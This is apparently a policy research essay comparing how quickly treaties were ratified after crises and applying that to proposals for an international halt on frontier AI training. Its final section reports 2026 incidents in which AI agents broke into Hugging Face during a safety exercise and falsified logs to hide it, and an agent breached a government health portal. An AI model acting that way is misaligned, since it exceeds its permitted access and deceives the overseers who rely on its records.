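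The Security Council acted much sooner, unanimously adopting Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks. The resolution ordered all states to criminalise terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven, and report on their own progress within ninety days. Many of these duties resembled those in the convention, which the Council also urged states to join. No parliament had to approve the resolution, because states agree to carry out the Council's decisions when they join the United Nations. States still had to change their own laws. The resolution also did not define terrorism, so governments could apply it to very different groups.

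A Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen members' votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. None had much reason to do so in September 2001, because all five regarded terrorism as a threat to themselves and the resolution targeted private groups and their funders. On other subjects, the Council can impose a rule on the rest of the world if the five accept it, but any of the five can block a rule it does not want to follow. Permanent members also shield their allies, as Russia and China did when they vetoed sanctions on Syria.

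The United States and China disagreed for months over whether a UN Security Council resolution on COVID-19 should mention WHO. The Council did not adopt one until 1 July 2020, five months after the emergency declaration. The resolution called for ceasefires in armed conflicts but placed no new health duties on states.

### The *Titanic* and Lockerbie treaties

The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. Governments signed the first convention on safety at sea on 20 January 1914, with rules on lifeboats, ships' radios and ice patrols. It was due to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War broke out and it never entered into force. As with SALT II, a second crisis interrupted ratification. A replacement signed in 1929 took effect in 1933. Some safety improvements came sooner. An ice patrol was working in the North Atlantic by 1914, and Britain and the United States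 had tightened their own safety rules.

On 21 December 1988, a bomb containing plastic explosive destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. A convention signed on 1 March 1991 requires states to ensure that manufacturers add a chemical marker to plastic explosives so that airport equipment can detect them. The convention needed 35 ratifications, including at least five by states that produce such explosives, and entered into force on 21 June 1998.

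The table counts from each crisis. For COVID-19, the count begins with the emergency declaration.

| Crisis | Instrument | Days to an agreed text | Days to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | Safety-at-sea convention | 645 | Never |
| Lockerbie | Plastic explosives convention | 800 | 3,469 |
| 11 September | Terrorist financing convention | Text already existed | 211 |
| 11 September | Resolution 1373 | 17 | 17 |
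| COVID-19 | Amended health regulations | 1,584 | 2,059 |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement | 1,937, without its annex | Not yet open for signature |

Ratification took up most of the time counted here for the plastic explosives and terrorist financing conventions. The delay to the Pandemic Agreement has come entirely from negotiating the text, so faster votes in national parliaments would not have shortened it.

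### Explanations for the delay

Chatham House treats the response to COVID-19 as a failure that planners for an AI crisis should try to avoid. In its account, people disagreed about where the virus came from, distrusted experts and blamed particular countries, so governments never saw the pandemic as a shared threat. WHO had already been weakened and could not enforce its rules. Governments put their own populations first, especially when buying vaccines.

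Blame probably damaged cooperation in 2020, as the argument in the Security Council suggests, but it explains the later delay less well. The United States and China both joined the consensus on the health regulations in 2024, and the remaining disputes over the annex concern access to pathogens and vaccines rather than the origin of the virus. Clear responsibility does not always prevent agreement either. The Chernobyl accident happened in the Soviet Union, which was the first major nuclear power to ratify both conventions.

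WHO's lack of enforcement powers is also a doubtful explanation for the slow negotiations. The International Atomic Energy Agency could not force its members to accept nuclear safety rules in 1986 either, but like WHO, it gave them somewhere to negotiate. Chatham House's conclusion that COVID-19 produced little or no lasting international architecture seems too pessimistic, since the amended regulations now bind most countries.

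An explanation based on unequal burdens fits the evidence better. Giving early warning of a nuclear accident is a small burden for the sender, and Resolution 1373 gave every state broadly the same duties. Under the Pandemic Agreement, some countries would give up control of their pathogens and others would give up vaccines and technology, and each side wants assurance about the other's contribution first. However, governments can accept unequal burdens quickly if those with the largest burdens also fear what will happen without an agreement. Germany took on the largest share of the euro rescue fund within eight months because it had a great deal to lose from the crisis. By the time the pandemic talks began in late 2021, many rich countries had already vaccinated most of their adults and had less to gain from a new treaty.

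A ready text helps but does not guarantee quick action. The terrorist financing convention went from four parties to 22 in six months because governments had finished negotiating it before the attacks. Governments took more than four years to amend the health regulations, even though they already had a text and a standing procedure for changing it. After Lockerbie, they needed 26 months to agree on a text and then over seven years to bring it into force.

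Attention had faded by the time governments were trying to finish the Pandemic Agreement. WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, a year before the negotiators' first deadline. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by an advocacy group for developing countries, reports that a few delegations said in September 2026 that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. Negotiators were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. It is hard to say how much fading attention contributed to the delay, because deep disagreements would have prolonged the talks anyway.

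The US Senate consented to the plastic explosives convention in 1993, but Congress did not pass the law needed to carry it out until April 1996, as part of a larger anti-terrorism act. The law passed after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, which suggests that crisis pressure had an effect.

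## How the cases compare with ordinary ratification

Environmental treaties typically take more than four years after adoption to enter into force. The Paris Agreement took 328 days, and several of the other fast cases took even less. But fast ratification is more unusual for some kinds of treaty than for others, and studies covering thousands of ratifications provide a baseline for comparison.

### How long ratification usually takes

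In *Environmental ratification moves*, Mazzega compiled dates for 51 environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018. The median time from adoption to entry into force was 1,615 days, and the median time between a state's signature and its ratification was 972 days. The means are higher because some states ratify decades late. Speed also varies greatly between treaties. Half of the Paris Agreement's ratifications came within 328 days of its adoption, compared with 4,812 days for a 1997 convention on shared rivers.

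Treaties on some subjects enter into force faster than others. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 50 agreements, 29 of them on intellectual property. The median time to entry into force was 3.56 years for the intellectual property treaties and 1.86 years for the rest. The intellectual property treaties required a median of only five ratifications, compared with twenty for the rest, so a low ratification requirement does not guarantee quick entry into force.

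Treaties between two countries should be easier to bring into force, since only two governments have to ratify. Of the bilateral investment treaties from 1959 to 2007 that Haftel and Thompson studied, about half took effect within two years and nearly 80 per cent by the end of the period. Brazil signed fourteen in the 1990s and ratified none. Domestic approval rules made a large difference. The statistical model predicts that almost all treaties would be in force within five years if neither country needed its legislature's approval, but only about half if the stricter of the two needed a majority in both chambers.

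*An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* examines 352 multilateral treaties. US presidents took an average of 1.8 years to send a treaty to the Senate, and the average ratification time was two years. The United States eventually ratified 268 of the treaties, about three-quarters. Those that needed new domestic legislation took more than two years longer. These averages probably overstate the usual delay, because the sample includes treaties from before 1967 only if they were still pending then. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, is missing because the United States ratified it in 1963.

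The same study found that presidents with more allies in Congress took longer to submit treaties, which supports its argument about scarce Senate time. If that argument is right, a crisis speeds up ratification partly by making a treaty more urgent than the bills competing with it.

A crisis may speed up signing more than ratifying. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, compared the two steps for 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. Countries with more diplomats at the United Nations signed sooner but did not ratify sooner. Elsig and Milewicz argue that diplomats who help to write a treaty press their governments to sign it but have little influence over ratification at home. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to the terrorist financing convention rose from 42 to 131, but many of those countries were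 slow to ratify it.

The states that matter most to an agreement sometimes ratify it sooner than others. Fredriksson and Gaston (2000), in *Ratification of the 1992 Climate Change Convention*, found that countries with higher carbon dioxide emissions ratified that convention sooner, as did countries with stronger civil liberties. They attribute the emissions result to political pressure on large polluters. However, the convention set no binding emissions targets, so large polluters gave up little by ratifying it.

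### How researchers count states that have not ratified

Averaging the time taken by completed ratifications is misleading because it leaves out states that have not yet ratified. Four of these studies, all except Mazzega's and KEI's, avoid this by using duration models, which include those states.

A duration model divides time into short periods and calculates, for each one, what share of the states that had not ratified at the start had done so by the end. A state that has not ratified stays in the calculation for as long as researchers can observe it, after which the model drops it rather than treating it as having refused.

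Suppose that ten countries sign a treaty at different times and four ratify within a year of signing. Two of the other six signed only a year before the data end, so what they will do in their second year is unknown. Two of the remaining four ratify in their second year. After one year, 60 per cent of the countries are still waiting. Half of those observed in the second year then ratify, so the model estimates that 30 per cent are still waiting after two years and 70 per cent have ratified. Counting only the countries that had ratified would give 100 per cent, and treating the two recent signatories as refusals would give 60 per cent.

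The models then compare countries with different characteristics. If allies are 20 per cent more likely than other countries to ratify at any given moment, they will tend to ratify sooner. In these models, a government that will never ratify looks the same as one that has not ratified yet, which matters most for treaties signed shortly before the data end.

### The cases side by side

The table lists sixteen agreements that followed a crisis or faced a deadline, starting with the fastest to enter into force. All intervals are in days. The first interval runs from the start of the crisis or, for the trade agreement, from the United Kingdom's departure from the EU. The second is zero where the text was adopted or settled on the day signing began. "For its purpose" means the agreement could enter into force without those states but could not work properly. "No fixed list" means no single state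 could block entry into force and it is debatable which states the agreement needed.

| Agreement | Crisis to text | Text to signature | Signature to last pivotal state | Signature to entry into force | Entry-into-force rule | Pivotal states | In place before the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | 153 | 0 | 1,232 | 31 | Any 3 states, then 30 days | 7, for its purpose | Guidelines and institution |
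| Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention | Text existed | No signature | 24 from the attack | 54 from the attack | 30 days after accession | 1 | Text and institution |
| Partial Test Ban | About 280 | 11 | 66 | 66 | All 3 negotiating states | 3 | Draft text |
| EU–UK trade agreement | 328 | 6 | 120 | 122 | Both parties | 2 | Neither |
| Nuclear accident assistance | 153 | 0 | 1,232 | 153 | Any 3 states, then 30 days | 7, for its purpose | Guidelines and institution |
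| Paris Agreement | No sudden crisis | 132 | 134 | 196 | 55 parties with 55% of emissions, then 30 days | 2, for its purpose | Text and institution |
| European Stability Mechanism (ESM) | 650 | 0 | 238 | 238 | States with 90% of capital | 4 | Neither |
| Finland's NATO protocol | 131 | 0 | 273 | 273 | All allies | 30 | Standard text and institution |
| Amended health regulations | 1,584 | No signature | – | 475 from adoption | Automatic for states that do not object | No fixed list | Text and institution |
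| Sweden's NATO protocol | 131 | 0 | 611 | 611 | All allies | 31 | Standard text and institution |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 2,974 | 95 | – | 765 | 22 states, 17 of them with reactors, then 90 days | No fixed list | Institution |
| Article 136 amendment | 336 | No signature | 760 from adoption | 768 from adoption | All EU members | 27 | Institution |
| Terrorist financing convention | Text existed | Already open | – | 821, or 211 from the attacks | 22 states, then 30 days | No fixed list | Text |
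| Plastic explosives convention | 800 | 0 | – | 2,669 | 35 states, 5 of them producers | No fixed list | Institution |
| *Titanic* safety convention | 645 | 0 | – | Never | Fixed date in July 1915 | No fixed list | Neither |
| Pandemic Agreement | 1,937, without its annex | Not yet open | – | Not yet | 60 states, then 30 days | No fixed list | Institution |

In eight of the sixteen cases, the agreement took effect within a year of signature or, for Syria, within a year of the attack. Only six cases meet the stricter test that all pivotal states ratify within twelve months. The two nuclear accident conventions fail it because the United Kingdom did not ratify them until 1990.

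Five of the eight fast agreements needed a new text after the crisis began. For four of those five, agreeing on the text took longer than bringing it into force, and for the fifth, the convention on nuclear assistance, the two steps took equally long. Measuring only the time from signature therefore leaves out at least half of the delay for new agreements.

### Testing the causes of speed

Six of the eight fast agreements started from a text, a draft or detailed guidelines that existed before the crisis, compared with three of the other eight. A prepared text saves drafting time and may also speed up ratification. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, found that states joined multilateral disarmament treaties sooner when the terms were precise. Sweden's NATO protocol fits this explanation worst, because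 it used a standard text but still took 611 days.

Existing institutions were about as common among the fast agreements as among the slow ones. Five of the eight fast agreements had one, as did six of the eight slow ones. Onderco and Vignoli found that states were quicker to join disarmament treaties that gave more responsibility to outside bodies, perhaps because governments trust a treaty more when someone else checks compliance. An institution can also speed up what happens after a state joins, as it did when inspectors reached Syria within weeks. But the World Health Organization already existed when COVID-19 appeared, and its members still took more than five years to adopt the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted without its annex.

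The number of pivotal states seems more important. Five of the six agreements that pass the stricter test had four or fewer. The clearest comparison comes from the euro crisis, where the ESM treaty took effect in less than a third of the time the Article 136 amendment needed. Diallo points out that few scholars have studied entry-into-force thresholds, so there is little research to check this against. The SALT II arms treaty fits the pattern worst because it had only two parties and never entered into force. Finland's protocol also fits poorly, since thirty allies each had a veto and all ratified within nine months.

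Many of the agreements that were ratified quickly imposed light or familiar duties. The test ban left out underground tests, the notification convention mainly required a warning, and the Paris Agreement let each country choose its own target. Statistical studies disagree about how much this matters. In a study of 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties, Spilker and Koubi found that "hard" treaties, which have features such as formal dispute procedures, deterred ratification. Onderco and Vignoli found that states were slower to join disarmament treaties with heavier obligations. But an analysis of arms control agreements by Uppsala University (2026) found that neither the number of verification mechanisms nor the presence of compliance and dispute procedures had a statistically significant effect on whether signatories ratified.

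The two findings on arms treaties may be compatible, because one concerns how long states take to ratify and the other whether they ratify at all. Heavy obligations could delay ratification without preventing it. Among the fast cases, the ESM fits this pattern worst, because its members quickly accepted very large liabilities.

A fixed date with a visible penalty pushed governments to finish the EU–UK trade agreement, the Paris Agreement and the 2021 extension of New START. The penalty has to be hard to avoid. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement missed their May 2024 deadline and received more time. Even an unavoidable penalty may not be enough. New START fits this pattern worst, because it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The test ban is also an exception, because its parties acted quickly without a fixed date.

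The United States joined the Paris Agreement without submitting it to the Senate, where it would probably have been defeated, and Assad could take Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention by decree. The research mostly supports the explanation that ratification is faster when leaders can bypass the legislature. Spilker and Koubi found that supermajority requirements made ratification less likely, which is consistent with Haftel and Thompson's results. In *Wait 'til next year?*, a dissertation on the law of the sea treaties, Irish (2013) concluded that earlier research had overestimated the role of leaders and underestimated that of legislators and domestic rules. The Partial Test Ban fits this explanation worst, since it was among the fastest cases despite needing a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

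Avoiding the legislature can also change the kind of agreement governments make. Uppsala University notes that negotiators designed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a political agreement so that it would not need Senate ratification. That removed the delay, but no state ratified a binding commitment.

None of the six causes was present in every fast case. Finland's and Sweden's protocols suggest that the list also leaves out whether each government is willing to ratify. A good procedure lets willing governments move quickly but does little to make an unwilling one ratify. The two protocols were alike on nearly all six causes, and Sweden's took longer mainly because of what Turkey and Hungary wanted from Sweden.

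### Why the fast cases can mislead

The table includes the fast cases because they were fast and the slow ones for contrast, so its even split doesn't show how often a crisis leads to fast ratification. Nobody seems to have counted all the crises after which governments sought a treaty, including those where they never agreed on a text.

Choosing cases by their outcome can also make a cause look stronger than it is. Suppose a prepared text is available in 60 of 100 crises, and fast ratification follows in six of those 60 and in four of the other 40. The rate is 10 per cent either way, so the text makes no difference. But someone who looked only at the ten fast cases would find a prepared text in six of them and might conclude that it caused their speed. The slow cases in the table reduce this problem but do not remove it, because they were not chosen at random either.

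The larger studies have a milder version of the same problem. Haftel and Thompson point out that whatever makes a government eager to sign a treaty may also make it quick to ratify. They tested for this with a second model that also covered signing, and the results were largely the same. Their data still begin with signed treaties, so they cannot show how often negotiations fail.

The causes also tend to occur together. Syria's accession combined four of the six with a threat of air strikes, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone how much each contributed. The sixteen agreements come from only eleven crises or deadlines, too few to separate six causes statistically.

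Governments also influence one another. Nazarova (2022), in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, devotes a chapter to estimating ratification times when countries' decisions depend on each other, a dependence that simpler models can leave out. When 28 allies ratify Finland's protocol within months, they are responding partly to the same pressure and partly to each other, so their ratifications are not 28 independent tests of what makes a state ratify quickly.

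Comparisons within a single crisis avoid some of these problems because more of the circumstances stay the same. Examples are Finland and Sweden, the ESM and the Article 136 amendment, and the terrorist financing convention before and after September 2001. The last is the best evidence that a crisis can speed up ratification, because states ratified the convention much faster after the attacks even though the text and the rule had not changed.

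### How rare fast ratification is

Mazzega finds that the delays for environmental treaties roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few very long waits pull the average above the median. If the time from signature to ratification has this shape, with its median of 972 days and average of 1,404, roughly one ratification in eight comes within a year.

The chance that all the pivotal states ratify within a year is much lower than the chance that a given one does. If three states each had a one-in-eight chance and decided independently, all three would have about a one-in-500 chance of ratifying in time. With four states, the chance would be about one in 4,000. The real chance is probably higher, because governments respond to one another and a crisis puts pressure on all of them at once. But the one-in-eight figure is too high, because it leaves out signatories that never ratified.

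These odds do not apply to every kind of treaty. Three of the four earlier NATO enlargements used as comparisons for Finland's entered into force within a year without an acute crisis, and so did three of the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Fast ratification is fairly common when only two governments are involved or the text is routine. It is much rarer when a new treaty places heavy obligations on several states, any of which could block it. The ESM is the only treaty in the table that clearly fits that description and took effect within a year of signature.

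Even fewer cases are fast when the time is counted from the crisis. Five agreements in the table took effect within a year of the crisis they followed: Syria's accession, the two nuclear accident conventions, the terrorist financing convention and, narrowly, the test ban. In each case, governments already had a text, a draft or guidelines to work from. None of the sixteen was drafted from scratch and ratified by every pivotal state within a year of the crisis. Sixteen cases cannot show that this never happens, but because several were included for their speed, an example was more likely to appear here than in a random sample.

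## Whether crisis speed could replace advance ratification of an AI halt

Researchers have drafted agreements to halt the training of the most capable AI systems, but no government has signed one. Governments could ratify a halt in advance, wait for a crisis to negotiate one, or prepare a text now and formally approve it during a crisis.

### Two proposals for a halt

Under the Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty, states would ratify an obligation to halt that took effect only once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues propose that the institutes oversee mandatory audits of any model trained above a threshold of computing power, and of its developer's information security and governance. In a short outline of the treaty, the Observatory suggested that companies could continue if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing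 control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, the limit it says society accepts for nuclear reactors.

The other proposal is for a halt with no trigger, which would apply as soon as the agreement is in force and could last for decades. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more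 capable, and it moves all large groups of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist, so they describe how governments might build up to it in stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
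2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They lead negotiations on binding limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the halt to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They develop it once they have solutions.

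Scher and colleagues present these stages as one hypothetical path and do not recommend it over others.

### What the drafts provide on entry into force

The Observatory's outline doesn't set a number of ratifications or a waiting period. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has fifteen articles, none of which covers signature, ratification or entry into force. Scher and colleagues' draft follows the same outline, and its closing articles cover revision and withdrawal but not how the agreement begins.

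But both drafts count their deadlines from entry into force. Within 120 days of that date, each state must find every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, move it to a declared facility and submit a register.

The omission is easy to repair, but if it remained, the Vienna Convention's default rule would require unanimity among the negotiating states. That would do no harm if only the United States and China had negotiated, but if thirty governments had taken part, any of them could delay the halt. The 1963 test ban is a better model because its entry into force depended only on its three pivotal states.

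### The case for waiting

Governments can't ratify an AI halt they don't support, and a crisis may be the only thing that changes their minds. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes binding coordination on AI as close to impossible at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and prefers to shield them from regulation. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

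Fear has already shifted these positions a little. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reported in May 2026 that officials were exploring an emergency channel between Washington and Beijing. The Trump administration had earlier shown little interest in continuing its predecessor's talks with China on AI. Officials attributed the change to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that many in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon.

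Waiting also avoids fixing the terms too early. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The right threshold also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held and a limit agreed today took effect in two years, developers could use the permitted amount to build what would take nine times as much computing power today.

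A treaty can let an institution adjust the numbers without another round of ratification, which weakens this argument. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it.

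An agreement ratified in advance may address the wrong danger, and that risk is harder to guard against. The crises that Wilkinson and colleagues consider include cascading failures in financial markets and autonomous weapons that misidentify their targets. A limit on training would do little about systems that companies or armies had already trained and deployed, whereas a government that waits will know which danger it has to deal with.

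### The case for ratifying in advance

The main argument for ratifying early is that fast ratification of a burdensome new treaty is too rare to rely on. A crisis can also strengthen a holdout's bargaining position, as Turkey showed over Sweden's NATO membership. With a halt, the United States and China would each know that the other could not achieve its aim alone. If either believed it was about to take the lead, it could demand a great deal in return for stopping.

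Delay is also more harmful with AI than in the earlier crises. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so governments may recognise a dangerous system only after someone has trained it. They would then have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be much more intrusive than controlling training alone. Chips also spread over time, and governments that come to see AI as strategically vital may start building secret facilities. According to the Observatory's outline, a breakthrough in methods could bring human-level AI within a few months of training.

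The two proposals differ on whether a dormant obligation would be enough. A note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against measures that only keep open the option of stopping AI research later, on the grounds that the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. If it does not, the trigger in the Observatory's treaty might not operate in time.

The trigger is the weakest part of the dormant obligation. It depends on tests of what AI models can do, and Scholefield and colleagues describe such testing as immature. Small changes in how testers word their questions can alter the results considerably, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute says its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A state that wanted to continue training could therefore ratify the treaty and later dispute that the trigger had occurred. Advance ratification would remove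 the wait for a parliamentary vote, but governments would still have to agree that the trigger had occurred.

Scholefield and colleagues discuss two ways to make the trigger harder to dispute. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would plainly justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that a system is safe. Their approach suits a dormant obligation better, because uncertainty would lead to a halt instead of preventing one.

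States may also hesitate to commit early if they cannot withdraw. Finke expects governments' views of AI to change faster than their views on most other subjects. He recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider started building one. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large groups of chips. The shorter notice would make it easier to persuade governments to join but would offer less protection if one changed its mind.

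The largest obstacle is that governments do not want to ratify now. Aalok Mehta, who directs a research centre on AI policy, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was almost no support among American policymakers even for formal talks with China on governing AI. Governments might accept a dormant obligation more easily because they would have to do little until someone triggered it. But they can also easily postpone ratification when there is no crisis, as Italy's five-year refusal to ratify the reform of the euro rescue fund shows.

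### Preparing a text and leaving approval for the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a middle course, in which governments develop "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, with agreed red lines, that they could adopt quickly after a disaster. AI safety institutes would receive formal powers to act in a crisis, and each country would decide beforehand who may take emergency decisions and under what conditions. Governments and companies would also prepare shutdown procedures and back-channels. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that if governments wait without preparing, a crisis will still produce rules, but probably bad ones.

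MIRI's researchers support much of this, although they want a halt sooner. Scher and colleagues consider it essential to have measures ready for "rapid adoption" once leaders are willing to act. They list steps governments could take immediately, such as mapping where AI chips are, developing ways to verify how people use them, and setting up hotlines. Governments could begin most of these under their own laws.

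The historical record gives the middle course some support, since six of the eight fast agreements began from an existing text, draft or set of guidelines. However, governments or their experts had usually worked on those texts themselves. The United States and the United Kingdom presented their partial test-ban draft in 1962 after almost four years of talks with the Soviet Union, so each side already knew what the other would refuse. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by contrast, states that its authors are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. It could save governments time on drafting, but they would still have to do all the bargaining.

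Wilkinson and colleagues also expect crisis conditions to "weaken vetoes". That seems true of small states that fear being blamed for a failure, but it was not true of Turkey and Hungary in 2022 and may not be true of a great power that distrusts its rival.

Legislatures could shorten the process further by approving a text in advance and leaving the government to ratify it when a crisis comes. American presidents can already choose when to ratify once the Senate has consented, as George W. Bush's long wait to ratify the 2003 NATO protocols showed. But supporters would have to persuade senators in calm conditions, which is also the difficulty with advance ratification. Until both governments ratified, neither would have a binding promise from the other.

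### Whether any treaty would be fast enough

Some evidence suggests that diplomacy would be too slow even with preparation. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was nonbinding and hardly anyone would dispute it, but it took more than a year to negotiate, according to a December 2025 opinion article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. The article also says that compliance is harder to check with AI than with nuclear weapons, because inspectors can count missiles and warheads but not algorithms.

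A year of talks held without an emergency is a poor guide to what frightened governments could do. The example does show that an agreement that avoids ratification can still be slow, because most of the delay can come from the two governments' distrust of each other.

Governments that could not wait for a treaty would have other options. The three nuclear powers paused testing without one from 1958 to 1961. If the United States and China both wanted a halt and no other permanent member objected, the UN Security Council could also impose one, as it imposed duties on terrorist financing in 2001.

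The United States could also stop alone for a time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Finke puts the American lead at around seven. That would give negotiators some time, but to stop alone, an American government would have to believe that China would eventually join.

### How a halt compares with the fast cases

The best reason to expect quick ratification is that few states are pivotal. Scher and colleagues think that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that the two together could bring in or restrain almost everyone else. If they didn't, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join as a state, so the draft proposes a separate arrangement like the one under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects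 Taiwanese nuclear facilities.

The duties a halt would impose are a strong reason to doubt that states could ratify it quickly. A halt cannot leave out on-site inspections as easily as the 1963 test ban did. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the facility and give written approval for every training run between the two thresholds. States would also have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for inspection, and each country could face up to twenty such inspections a year.

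The costs of a halt would also fall on a small number of companies with the money to resist it. Wilkinson and colleagues cite figures of $110 billion for annual private AI investment in the United States and $98 billion for expected total AI investment in China in 2025. The euro rescue fund imposed large liabilities too, but it spread them across millions of taxpayers, and banks and investors had good reason to want it.

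Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it already had an inspectorate, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on an agency that was more than ten years old when the treaty took effect. No international inspectorate exists for AI, so the parties to a halt would have to create one from scratch or build one out of national safety institutes.

Domestic approval is uncertain in the United States. A president could try to use an executive agreement, as Obama did for the Paris Agreement, but that agreement avoided binding limits on emissions. A halt would impose binding limits on private companies and would probably need new legislation. China's Standing Committee would be unlikely to delay a halt that the country's leaders wanted.

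AI also has no fixed deadline like the end of the Brexit transition. Governments could make a halt easier to approve by making it temporary, as the euro states did with their first rescue fund. Finke recommends a halt of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. A time limit might speed up approval, but companies confident that the halt would end could spend the time preparing to train larger systems.

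### A timeline in days

Suppose an incident convinces the American and Chinese governments that they need a halt. The warning time is the number of days between that incident and the last day a halt would still prevent the harm. Nobody knows how long it would be, and it could be zero if the incident is itself the catastrophe.

The table uses durations from the historical cases. Without a prepared text, governments take 650 days to agree on one and sign it, as they did with the euro rescue treaty. With a text already negotiated, they sign after 131 days, the interval between Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the signing of Finland's NATO protocol. Ratification then takes either 238 days, as it did for the euro treaty, or 66 days, as it did for the test ban. If both states have ratified in advance, activating the halt takes 17 days, as long as the Security Council took in 2001. The last column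 adds the 120 days that the MIRI drafts allow for consolidating chips.

| Course | Treaty signed | Halt binding on both states | Chips in declared facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prepared text | Day 650 | Day 888 | Day 1,008 |
| Prepared text | Day 131 | Day 369 | Day 489 |
| Prepared text, ratified at test-ban speed | Day 131 | Day 197 | Day 317 |
| Ratified in advance | Before the crisis | Day 17 | Day 137 |

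If the warning time is less than 17 days, no approach works in time. Between 17 and 197 days, only advance ratification works. Between 197 and 369 days, a prepared text is enough if both states ratify it as quickly as the test ban was ratified. Between 369 and 888 days, a prepared text works even at the slower speed, but negotiating from scratch still takes too long. With more than 888 days, governments could wait for the crisis before negotiating.

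These values assume that both governments would obey the halt before anyone could check. If each insisted on knowing where the other's chips were, the cut-off points would be 137, 317, 489 and 1,008 days. A treaty ratified in advance could avoid most of this extra delay by requiring states to declare their chips immediately and leaving only the halt dormant. The 120 days may also be optimistic, since removing Syria's declared chemicals took about ten months, even with an experienced inspectorate and a government that had told inspectors where the chemicals were.

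The result for the first row depends heavily on which case is used. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two texts in 153 days. At that speed, a halt without a prepared text would bind both states on day 391, only 22 days later than with one. But the Chernobyl negotiators had guidelines to work from and were asking for much less than a halt would require. The harder a halt would be to negotiate, the more time governments could save by negotiating it beforehand.

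Advance ratification has a different weakness in that states may never complete it, as with SALT II. If the crisis came while ratification was still pending, governments would have to fall back on the prepared text, but they would have lost little time by trying. An outright rejection would do more damage. The US Senate voted down the comprehensive test ban in 1999, and no president has since persuaded it to approve the treaty.

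Temporary measures could fill part of the gap. If the United States stopped its own training on the day of the incident and its lead lasted six months, it could wait until about day 180. Negotiators with a prepared text would have signed the treaty by then, but even at the pace of the test-ban treaty, ratification would take about two weeks longer. The two governments could cover those two weeks by applying the treaty provisionally, if their own laws allowed it.

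### The response to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, the public learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the break-in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

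In late September, about ten weeks after the disclosure, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in the United States to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and create a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Around the same time, the Associated Press reported that Trump and leading American technology firms had signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and neither response is a treaty.

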